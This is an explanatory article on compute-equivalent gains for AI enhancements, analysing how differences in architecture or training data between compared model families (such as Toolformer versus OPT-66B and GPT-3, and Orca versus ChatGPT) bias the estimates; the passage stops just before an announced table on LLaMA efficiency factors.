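# Compute comparisons between AI models that differ in architecture or training data

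## What is a compute-equivalent estimate, and what should the two models have in common?

A compute-equivalent estimate expresses an improvement to an AI model as a multiple of the computation used to train it. Suppose a developer connects a language model to a calculator, and its score on a mathematics test rises to that of a second model that took five times as much computation to train. On that test, the calculator is worth a fivefold increase in training computation. Forecasters use such factors to combine kinds of progress that have no other common measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for instance, combines growth in raw computation with better algorithms into "effective training compute", which it estimates grows more than tenfold a year. The paper adds a further factor of three a year for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, based on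 an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic.

If the two models being compared also differ in architecture or training data, the factor includes the effects of those differences as well as the effect of the calculator.

### Training compute and scaling laws

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining, the first and most general training run, usually takes most of the computation. Developers then refine the model in smaller runs, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

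Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual approximation. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, in which the training program works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much, so 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens,

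C ≈ 6 × N × D.

OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 174.6 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 300 billion tokens (D). The formula 6ND therefore gives 6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula ignores the attention operation, which is typically less than a tenth of the total for models of this kind. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are used for each token, so N includes only those.

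A model with more parameters does not necessarily take more compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026) puts the training compute of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That is more than GPT-3's training compute, although GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters. Figures for training compute are also often guesses. In *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database of AI models, the best confidence grade allows for an error of a factor of 3 either way, and the worst allows for a factor of about 31. GPT-4 falls in the worst grade because its estimate is based on secondhand reports.

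A scaling law is a curve, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates performance to training compute. Performance usually means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of compute, L = (C₀/C)^0.050, where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Because the curve is so flat, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Lowering the loss by 1% takes about 22% more compute, and lowering it by 5% takes 2.8 times as much. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that constants such as C₀ have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens.

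The law assumes that the developer spends the compute well. A fixed budget can buy a big model with little training text or a small model with a lot of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split, and fitted the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model gets more parameters and more tokens. Compute-optimal training means choosing the N and D that minimise L for a given C, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces this to the exponents: α and β come out nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters close to 20 whatever the budget. The test case was Chinchilla, with 70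 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, against Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Their training compute was about the same. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that GPT-3 and Gopher are badly undertrained by that standard, at between 1 and 2 tokens per parameter. Developers of small models now deliberately use more tokens per parameter than the standard calls for, because a small model takes less compute to run. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

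### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the idea into a defined quantity. They studied post-training enhancements, which are techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, access to tools or better phrasing of the question. Each enhancement had its own benchmark (a standard test for models) and often its own unit. Davidson and colleagues saw no direct way to compare, for example, 10% more accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems with 10% more on a multiple-choice knowledge test, or with a 10% improvement in predicting text. They therefore converted all the gains into training compute, which they considered a good proxy for general capability because of scaling laws.

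The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the enhancement does. The definition has four steps:

1. Train a model compute-optimally with compute C, without the enhancement, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of an optimally trained model with the same compute C and with the enhancement.
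3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*, again with optimal training.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

In a toy example from Davidson and colleagues, an enhanced model trained with compute C performs as well as an unenhanced model trained with C′ = 5C, so the gain is 5. They add that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make the enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic, while extra pretraining tends to help with most tasks.

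The gain can also be defined by how much compute the enhancement saves at a fixed level of performance. Davidson and colleagues call this definition equally valid, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adopts it. If the gain is f(C), the improved method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with C. The two definitions give the same number only if the gain is the same at every scale. For chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, the gain usually grows with model size.

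### Getting a number from published results

Davidson and colleagues took scores from the papers that introduced each enhancement instead of running experiments. Step 3 requires an unenhanced model that scores exactly p*, which those papers seldom include. The researchers worked around this in three ways.

When a small enhanced model beats a larger unenhanced one, the comparison gives a lower bound on the gain. The larger model's compute was not enough to reach the enhanced score, so the gain must exceed the ratio of the two models' compute. A clear case is verification, in which a model proposes 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and a second, fine-tuned copy picks the most promising. A GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters with verification outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without it. OpenAI's compute figures for the two sizes are 1.20 × 10²² and 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so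 the gain is more than 26-fold.

In a **near-tie**, the enhanced model falls slightly short, but the gap is small compared with the differences that scaling makes on that benchmark. The same ratio is then a rough point estimate. For example, the estimate of about 10 for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the answers of stronger models, comes from a near-tie with ChatGPT.

The **fitted-curve method** needs unenhanced models at three or more scales and a simple curve, P = f(C), that fits their scores P as a function of compute C. The gain is the compute at which the curve reaches the enhanced model's score, divided by the compute the enhanced model actually used. For an enhanced model ME, this is f⁻¹(P(ME))/C(ME).

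The results for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on scientific papers, give some idea of how far to trust the curve. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which had about 9 times its compute. The gain is therefore below 9, and the estimate from the curve was 5. On the harder MATH benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which gives a gain above 67. The estimate from the curve was 1,700, or 1.2 million when Minerva also took a majority vote over many attempts. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these numbers implausibly high. No unenhanced model scored as well on MATH, so the estimates there required extending the curve far beyond its data.

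Later papers use the curve under several names. *LeRoPE* (2026), on a change to how models encode word order, reports a "compute multiplier". *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) inverts a fitted scaling law to express the harm from repeated training text as an equivalent loss of compute. Both papers compare models by their loss, which tends to follow a smoother curve than benchmark scores do. In the repetition experiments, loss increases of only 2 to 4% translated into large compute gaps. The conversion to compute magnifies any other small effect on one model's performance in the same way, even if the effect is unrelated to the enhancement.

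### Which pairs of models count

An appendix to the paper by Davidson and colleagues sets out which pairs qualify. It announces four requirements and then lists five, for a larger model and an enhanced model:

1. The larger model does not have the enhancement.
2. The enhanced model has it.
3. The larger model took more training compute than the enhanced one.
4. If possible, the enhanced model performs better.
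5. If possible, the two models have the same architecture and training method, apart from model size, amount of data and the enhancement itself.

Architecture is the layout of a model's computations, including what kinds of layers it has and how they connect. Using two models with the same architecture and training method makes it possible to attribute the ratio to the enhancement, but the appendix does not require this. If no such pair exists, the fallback is the pair with the most similar architectures and training methods. The ratio is then used without correction for the remaining differences. Davidson and colleagues note in a footnote that scaling laws could in some cases compensate for a difference in architecture, but they did not do this. They do ask for an explicit note of anything that might raise or lower the estimate.

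Another rule in the appendix makes the optional requirement more important. When a benchmark has several valid pairs, the procedure keeps the highest gain unless there is a specific reason to reject a pair. This is sound if the gains are true lower bounds, because the highest bound is the tightest. But when the models in a pair differ in other ways, the rule can select the pair whose gain is most inflated by those differences.

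The cleanest comparisons are between models from one family, meaning models that share architecture, training data and training method and differ only in size and amount of training. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) defines the term in nearly the same way, by number of parameters and number of tokens. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that families vary widely in how efficiently they convert training compute into capabilities. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues define the gain relative to a family. Step 3 is to estimate how much more compute *this kind of model* would need, which can't be measured directly on a model of another kind.

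Any other difference between the two models that also affects their performance is what statisticians call a confounder. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of people who are exposed to a substance X and also smoke more than others. If they fall ill more often, the cause may be X, smoking or both, and a study that ignores smoking will be wrong by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. An epidemiologist with thousands of patients can compare exposed smokers with unexposed smokers, but a comparison of two language models has only one case on each side, which leaves no data to adjust for a confounder.

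Models that share a brand name do not necessarily form a family. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve to OpenAI's GPT series and estimated that reasoning training gave o1 a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 9x over GPT-4o on a set of hard science questions. But pretraining methods may also have improved between GPT generations. If they did, the curve includes those improvements in the effect of compute, so it rises too steeply and the estimated gain is too low. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk.

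Two models from the same family can still give a misleading estimate if they are far from compute-optimal. Inefficient use of compute in training the larger model inflates the ratio, and in training the enhanced model shrinks it. Davidson and colleagues first estimated chain-of-thought prompting from PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size, and got gains of 9 or more on several benchmarks. A second estimate, from models they expected to be less undertrained, gave between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. The eighth was unusable because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The new datasets were also less mathematical, so undertraining probably explains only part of the drop. The figure of 26 for verification has the same weakness, because the large GPT-3 is so undertrained.

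Researchers can make much better comparisons when they train the models themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares image-reading models that have a separate image-processing component with ones that don't, across 11 sizes of language model, using the same data mixture and optimisation settings throughout. Few differences other than that component could then explain the ratio of compute the two kinds of model need to reach the same loss.

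Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers, and they acknowledge that two of their 13 estimates compare models from different families. One compares Orca, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, to ChatGPT. The other compares Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools such as a calculator, to GPT-3 and another large model, OPT. The researchers say these mismatches add noise that makes the estimates less reliable, but argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative in aggregate. That holds if the errors fall in both directions, but not if the other differences between the models tend to favour the enhanced one.

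The count of two may also be low. The paper's estimate for LATS, a program that has a model search through possible solutions, compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data. The paper's summary table lists a gain above 20 for Toolformer and about 10 for Orca in the same column as the same-family estimates, without distinguishing them.

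## How does a difference between model families distort the estimate?

How far the ratio of training compute is off depends on how efficiently each of the two families uses compute.

### The distortion formula

Suppose all families follow the same scaling curve, except that some get more out of each unit of compute. A model from family i, trained with compute C, then has performance

P = f(e_i × C),

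where f is a function that rises with compute and e_i is the family's efficiency factor. A family with an efficiency factor of 2 needs half as much compute as a family with a factor of 1 to reach the same score.

Now compare a small model S, which has an enhancement, with a large model L, which doesn't. If the enhancement is worth a factor g, S performs as though it had g times its actual compute, so its performance is f(g × e_S × C_S). The performance of L is f(e_L × C_L). If the two models tie, then

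g × e_S × C_S = e_L × C_L,

and dividing both sides by e_L × C_S gives

C_L/C_S = g × e_S/e_L.

The left-hand side is the number researchers report as the compute-equivalent gain. The true gain is g, so the reported number is off by a factor of e_S/e_L.

For example, suppose the enhancement is worth a factor of 3 and S's family is four times as efficient as L's. If S took 10²² FLOP to train, S with the enhancement will tie with a version of L that took 12 × 10²² FLOP. The reported gain is 12, four times the true gain.

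The formula multiplies the two factors, which only approximates their combined effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that when changes to architecture and training were measured one at a time, the product of their gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9.

### When the error inflates and when it deflates

The reported gain is too high if S's family is more efficient than L's, and too low if it is less efficient. For example, if g = 3 and S's family is a quarter as efficient as L's, S would tie with a model from L's family that had 0.75 times S's compute. The enhancement would seem to do harm even though it triples S's effective compute.

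The estimated gain from LATS may be too low. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test, and Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's compute at about 10 times GPT-3.5's, based on outside guesses. If OpenAI's training methods improved between GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4, then e_S/e_L is below 1 and the true gain is higher than the estimate.

If S beats L instead of tying with it, as in most of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues, the equation becomes an inequality:

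g × e_S/e_L > C_L/C_S.

If S and L belong to the same family, e_S/e_L is 1 and the result is a lower bound on g, but between families it is only a lower bound on the product of g and e_S/e_L. For example, a reported gain of "more than 20" implies only that g is more than 5 if S's family is four times as efficient as L's, and only that g is more than 1, meaning the enhancement helps, if S's family is 20 times as efficient. The reported bound is sure to hold for g only if S's family is no more efficient than L's, and the comparison provides no evidence of that.

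### Testing the small model without its enhancement

The simplest check is to compare L with S without the enhancement. Papers that introduce an enhancement usually report S's score without it as their baseline.

If S already ties with L without the enhancement, then e_S × C_S = e_L × C_L, so e_S/e_L equals C_L/C_S. The difference between the families then accounts for the whole reported gain. If S beats L once it has the enhancement, g must be above 1, but it could be 1.1 or 100.

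If the unenhanced S falls short of L, the enhancement must account for part of the ratio. To find out how much, one needs a third model M, from L's family, that ties with the unenhanced S. Then e_S × C_S = e_L × C_M. Substituting this into the inequality removes both efficiency factors:

g > C_L/C_M.

In the example above, M would have 4 × 10²² FLOP and L has 12 × 10²², which gives the correct gain of 3. This compares two models from the same family, M and L, and uses S only to set the starting point.

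### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open language model that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in 2021, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. They showed GPT-J a few examples of text containing tool calls and had it insert possible calls into a large collection of web text. They ran those calls and kept the ones whose results made the next words easier for GPT-J to predict. Then they fine-tuned GPT-J on the web text with the useful calls included.

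Davidson and colleagues put Toolformer's training compute at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly all of it from GPT-J's pretraining. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 times as much, and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, took 1.1 × 10²³, about 7 times as much. They report these ratios as the gains, above 20 where Toolformer beats GPT-3 and above 7 on question answering, where it beats only OPT-66B.

Schick and colleagues also tested three versions of GPT-J without tools, which makes the check possible. One is the original model. Another had the same fine-tuning on web text, but without any tool calls in it. The last is Toolformer itself with the tools switched off. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

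| Benchmark | GPT-J | GPT-J, fine-tuned on plain text | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | OPT-66B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Completing factual statements* | | | | | | |
| SQuAD | 17.8 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| Google-RE | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| T-REx | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| *Arithmetic word problems* | | | | | | |
| ASDiv | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
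| SVAMP | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 4.9 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 7.9 | 19.8 |
| *Question answering* | | | | | | |
| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |

The averages and corrected gains below appear in neither paper. They are simple arithmetic on the published figures.

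**The comparison with OPT-66B fails the check.** On the three question-answering sets, GPT-J without any enhancement averages 25.1% and OPT-66B averages 25.2%. Toolformer with its tools switched off beats OPT-66B on all three. So GPT-J does about as well as OPT-66B on these questions with a seventh of the compute, and this difference accounts for the entire reported gain. The tools raise the average from 25.1% to 30.9%, but the comparison with OPT-66B provides no way to convert that improvement into compute.

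OPT-66B does poorly elsewhere too. The original GPT-J beats it on all three arithmetic sets and on two of the three sets of factual statements. One likely reason is that OPT-66B was trained on less text. By the figures Davidson and colleagues use, it was trained on about 280 billion tokens, or 4 for each parameter. GPT-J's compute implies about 420 billion tokens, or 70 for each parameter.

**The comparison with GPT-3 gives better evidence.** GPT-J does much worse than GPT-3 on factual statements, and its arithmetic average is about half of GPT-3's (7.5% against 14.6%). Toolformer beats GPT-3 on all six of these sets, often by a wide margin, so the enhancement must account for at least part of the factor of 20.

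A stricter test needs a smaller GPT-3 model that ties with GPT-J. Schick and colleagues didn't test one, but the GPT-J page on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has a table with scores for both families. On four tests of language and common sense, GPT-J scored 69.7%, 65.3%, 66.1% and 76.5%. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained with 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, scored 70.3%, 64.5%, 67.4% and 78.0%. With that model as M, the corrected gain is above 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.2 × 10²² ≈ 26. The next larger GPT-3 model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained with 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, beat GPT-J on all four tests. Even with that model as M, the gain would be above 13.

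This supports the published figure of 20 fairly well, but only if GPT-J does as well relative to GPT-3 on arithmetic and factual statements as it does on those four tests. According to the notes to the table on Hugging Face, the testing software and task phrasing differed, so the scores might not be directly comparable. Both families' training data may also contain some of the test questions, according to the same notes.

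Only part of the improvement on arithmetic comes from the calculator. On ASDiv, Toolformer with its tools off scores 14.8%, slightly more than GPT-3. Schick and colleagues suspect that GPT-J got better at arithmetic from seeing many worked calculations in the fine-tuning text. With its tools on, Toolformer beats GPT-J by 33 points. About 2 of those points come from the extra web text, 5 from the examples of tool calls and 26 from running the tools. The 7 points gained without running the tools would be enough to report a compute gain above 20 on ASDiv.

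**The figure of 20 has much less support on questions about time.** Schick and colleagues used two sets of these questions. One, Dateset, includes questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. GPT-J scored 3.9% on it, GPT-3 0.8% and Toolformer 27.3%. The pair fails the check because the smaller model was already ahead, even though the calendar helps. A model can't learn today's date from pretraining, so no amount of extra compute would be equivalent to the calendar. On the other set, TempLAMA, GPT-J scored 13.7%, GPT-3 15.5% and Toolformer 16.3%. The pair passes here, but twentyfold compute makes a difference of under 2 points, so a small advantage from different training data could decide the outcome.

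Translation shows what can happen without the check. In this test, a model reads an English paragraph and answers a question about it written in one of six other languages. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six, so looking only for a smaller enhanced model that beats a larger one would give a gain above 20. But the original GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six, and Toolformer didn't consistently beat GPT-J. Schick and colleagues suggest that GPT-J had more multilingual training data, while GPT-3 often failed to answer in English as instructed. When they translated the questions into English, GPT-J and GPT-3 scored within about 2 points of each other in every case. Davidson and colleagues correctly reported no gain for translation, which is the result of comparing Toolformer with GPT-J.

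The GPT-3 scores also allow a rough replacement for the estimate on question answering. Suppose that GPT-J and GPT-3 are equally efficient, as the Hugging Face table roughly suggests, and that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. Toolformer's average on the three sets is 42% of the way from GPT-J's to GPT-3's, so the gain is about 20.7^0.42 ≈ 3.5. The same method gives about 2 on TriviaQA, 4.5 on Natural Questions and 9.5 on Web Questions. A line through two points is weak evidence, but it suggests that "above 7" is too high for question answering as a whole.

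### The test on GPT-2 models

Schick and colleagues also ran an experiment that stays closer to a single model family. They applied their method to GPT-J and four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million, 355 million, 775 million and 1.6 billion parameters. They used three of the tools and compared each fine-tuned model's scores with and without tool calls.

The two smallest models did about equally well with and without the tools, except that the Wikipedia search engine helped them somewhat. The ability to use the other tools appeared at around 775 million parameters. Above that size, the models got better both at solving the tasks unaided and at using the tools, and even GPT-J showed a large gap between its results with and without tools.

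Comparing each model with and without tools rules out family differences as an explanation for the gap, but it makes a large compute-equivalent gain harder to show. Only the two largest GPT-2 models make good use of the tools, and one has about twice as many parameters as the other. If both were trained on the same amount of text, the best lower bound this pair could give is a gain of about 2. A bound of 20 would need a much larger GPT-2 model, which doesn't exist. Same-family comparisons are limited by the size of the family's largest model, which is a common reason for comparing models from different families.

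The scores without tools at four sizes would be enough for the fitted-curve method, but they come from models already trained on the examples of tool calls. The estimated gain would therefore include the effect of using the tools but not any gain from training on the examples.

The experiment also shows that g varies with model size. For most of the tools, it is about 1 in the smallest GPT-2 models and much larger in GPT-J, so a gain measured at one size shouldn't be applied to another.

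### Families with different slopes

So far, each family has had a single efficiency factor. On a chart of performance against the logarithm of compute, all families therefore have the same curve, shifted left or right. The shift is the same at every level of performance, so e_S/e_L is one number.

Real families can also differ in how steeply they improve. In Ruan's model of public language models, the capability of a model from family f is

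capability ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f,

with a separate slope θ_f and starting level ν_f for each family. Within families that have a consistent training method, this straight line fits well, and compute explains more than 90% of the variation in the main measure of capability. A single efficiency factor is the special case in which all families have the same slope.

Ruan also gives each family a separate slope for each of several capabilities, mainly general ability, reasoning and programming, so a family can be efficient at one kind of task and inefficient at another. The Toolformer scores are consistent with this, since GPT-J does far better than GPT-3 at answering questions in Spanish, with a twentieth of the compute, but far worse on TriviaQA. An efficiency ratio measured on one benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to the ratio on another.

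When the slopes differ, no single factor can correct a comparison between two families, because the right correction depends on the score at which the two models tie. Suppose that models of family A gain 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, models of family B gain 15, and both start from 0 points at 10²⁰ FLOP. To reach a score of P, family A needs 10^(20 + P/10) FLOP and family B needs 10^(20 + P/15). Family A therefore needs 10^(P/30) times as much compute as family B, which is 4.6 times as much at a score of 20, 10 times at 30, and 32 times at 45.

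The same thing happens when an enhancement changes the slope, and then the two definitions of the compute-equivalent gain disagree. Suppose a model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 20 without the enhancement and 30 with it. Without the enhancement, the model would need 10²³ FLOP to score 30, so the gain is 10 by the definition based on extra compute. With the enhancement, it needs only about 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to score 20, so the gain is 4.6 by the definition based on compute saved. Both numbers are correct, but the first is the gap between the curves at a score of 30 and the second is the gap at a score of 20. Davidson and colleagues ask for care when comparing results that use different definitions.

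*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how steeply loss falls as compute grows for two real architectures. The researchers trained small transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, and small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a relatively high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a factor of about 77, although this goes well beyond the models they trained, which had at most 29 million parameters.

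The same researchers compared a modern transformer with a version that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the two had nearly the same slope. So a single efficiency factor may be a reasonable approximation for transformers that differ only in smaller components, such as GPT-J and GPT-3, but it is a poor one for fundamentally different architectures.

Slopes can differ so much that the curves cross. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts the transformer's gain at more than 50 when developers have plenty of compute, but cites earlier research in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scales. If S were a transformer and L an LSTM, the same kind of comparison would underestimate the gain among very small models and overestimate it among large ones.

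### Does averaging remove the error?

Whether noisy estimates are still informative in aggregate, as Davidson and colleagues argue, depends on the kind of error. Taking logarithms of the distortion formula gives

log(reported gain) = log g + log(e_S/e_L).

If log(e_S/e_L) averages zero across estimates, the errors tend to cancel. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the average of 13 estimates, taken on the logarithmic scale, will typically be off by a factor of about 1.4, and the average of 100 by about 1.1.

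Averaging does not remove an error that all the estimates share. If the small model's family is four times as efficient in every pair, the average will be four times too high however many pairs there are. Adding more pairs would also make the wrong average look more certain.

There is reason to expect the estimates to share an error, because the small model in a comparison is often newer and benefits from better data and training methods. Researchers who develop an enhancement often can't afford to fine-tune the largest models, so they fine-tune a small one and compare it with a well-known large model. If better data and training methods halve the compute needed each year, a small model that is two years newer is four times as efficient for that reason alone. The comparisons of GPT-J with GPT-3 and of Orca with ChatGPT both follow this pattern. Newer models aren't always more efficient, though.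 OPT-66B came out a year after GPT-J and was far less efficient on these benchmarks.

The method of choosing pairs can also turn balanced errors into a shared upward error. Suppose that g is 3, and that the small model's family is equally likely to be four times as efficient as the large model's family or a quarter as efficient. In half of the cases, the reported gain will be 12. In the other half, the enhanced model would tie only with a model that had less compute. Those cases produce no valid pair, because the procedure that Davidson and colleagues use requires the unenhanced model to have more compute. The published estimates would then all be 12, and readers could not tell from them that half of the cases are missing. The rule of keeping the highest gain also pushes the estimates upward.

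The reply is still reasonable for the paper's main conclusion, that most of the enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. If the two estimates that Davidson and colleagues count as comparing different families were both too high by a factor of 7, the geometric mean of all 13 would be too high by a factor of 7^(2/13), or about 35%, which matters little when the gains range from about 5 to several thousand. The conclusion also doesn't depend on those two estimates. Without Toolformer, Orca and LATS, the main figure for every remaining enhancement with an estimate in the paper's summary table is still about 5 or more. Those figures share other sources of error, such as large models with too little training text and benchmarks chosen by the inventors of each enhancement.

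The reply doesn't show that the individual figures are accurate, and it would fail for a collection that mostly compares models from different families. Davidson and colleagues also propose using experiments to identify the most misleading estimates, then correcting or excluding them. The comparison with OPT-66B needs no new experiment, because GPT-J's scores are in the same table as Toolformer's.

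## What does it show when a fine-tuned open model matches a proprietary chat model?

The estimate for Orca is harder to check than the one for Toolformer, because OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's training compute and the chart used for the estimate doesn't include a score for Orca's base model.

### Reconstructing the gain of 10

Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) made Orca by distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a large and varied set of complex questions, with detailed explanations and reasoning. Then they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to imitate the answers. The chart by Davidson and colleagues compares Orca with GPT-4, ChatGPT (which then ran on GPT-3.5) and Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned LLaMA, on two collections of tests. AGIEval draws on exams written for people, and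 BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Davidson and colleagues treated Orca and ChatGPT as nearly tied, so the gain is the ratio of the two models' compute.

Orca's compute is the easier of the two to estimate. Its base model, LLaMA-13B, has 13 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 1 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives about 8 × 10²² FLOP. For the fine-tuning, Davidson and colleagues assumed 6 million examples of 1,000 tokens each, repeated four times, and got 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. They also estimated it from the hardware, assuming 20 processors running for 200 hours at half their peak speed, and got 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is about 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, not counting the compute that went into the teacher models.

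The pretraining figure also agrees with the hardware records. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports 135,168 processor-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model, which is 8 × 10²² FLOP if the processors ran at about half of peak speed.

Davidson and colleagues guessed ChatGPT's compute by assuming that GPT-3.5 took more than GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) and less than a tenth of GPT-4 (which they put at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP). That gives a range of 3 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 4 to 24 times Orca's compute. The geometric midpoint is √(4 × 24) ≈ 10, but nothing in the calculation makes it a better estimate than either end of the range.

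### Later evidence on the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version that OpenAI sold to developers, may have been much smaller than GPT-3. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes a way to measure one part of a model's architecture, its embedding size, from its outputs. At each step, a language model computes a list of d numbers, where d is the embedding size, and converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because the conversion is linear, any set of scores is a combination of d independent sets. Counting the independent sets in a large enough sample therefore reveals d.

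The researchers collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and got a raw estimate of 4,600 to 4,650 for the model's width. They think the true width is probably 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise the estimate and 4,096 is a power of two. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, so they think GPT-3.5 Turbo probably uses about 7 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters).

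The GPT-3 and LLaMA architectures fit this inference. Their 6.7-billion-parameter models both have an embedding size of 4,096, and their 13-billion-parameter models have embedding sizes of 5,140 and 5,120, respectively. Even the raw estimate would therefore suggest a model smaller than 13 billion parameters. But inferring size from width relies on an analogy with these models, and OpenAI could have chosen unusual proportions.

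Training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as model size. A model with 7 billion active parameters would need about 7 trillion training tokens to reach the bottom of the assumed range, and nearly 20 trillion to reach ten times Orca's compute. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1 trillion tokens. At that size, GPT-3.5 Turbo would have taken about as much compute as Orca if trained on 2 trillion tokens, and half as much if trained on 1 trillion.

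If so, the Orca estimate would have to be dropped, since the method requires the unenhanced model to have been trained with more compute. Orca's fine-tuning could still have been useful. OpenAI might have trained a small model very efficiently, or distilled it from a larger one, in which case the small model's own training compute would explain little of its ability. OpenAI might also have changed the model between the Orca tests in 2023 and the measurement published in 2024.

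Other methods of estimating the size of closed models are too imprecise to settle the matter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from price and speed at a factor of 2 or more. Li's own method estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can reproduce, and its 90% prediction interval extends about a factor of 3 either way. In mixture-of-experts models, factual knowledge also tracks total parameters more closely than active parameters. Training compute depends on active parameters, so a compute estimate based on factual knowledge could be much too high.

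### LLaMA-13B was already ahead of GPT-3

Touvron and colleagues report that Orca's base model, LLaMA-13B, outperforms GPT-3 on most benchmarks without any enhancement. It was trained with about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, so the compute ratio alone would suggest a gain of about 4.

The other LLaMA models also allow an estimate of the efficiency factor. For each benchmark, this is GPT-3's compute divided by the compute at which the LLaMA family reaches GPT-3's score. The last column below gives the factor, using a straight line between neighbouring LLaMA models on a logarithmic scale of compute. These factors are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the LLaMA paper.

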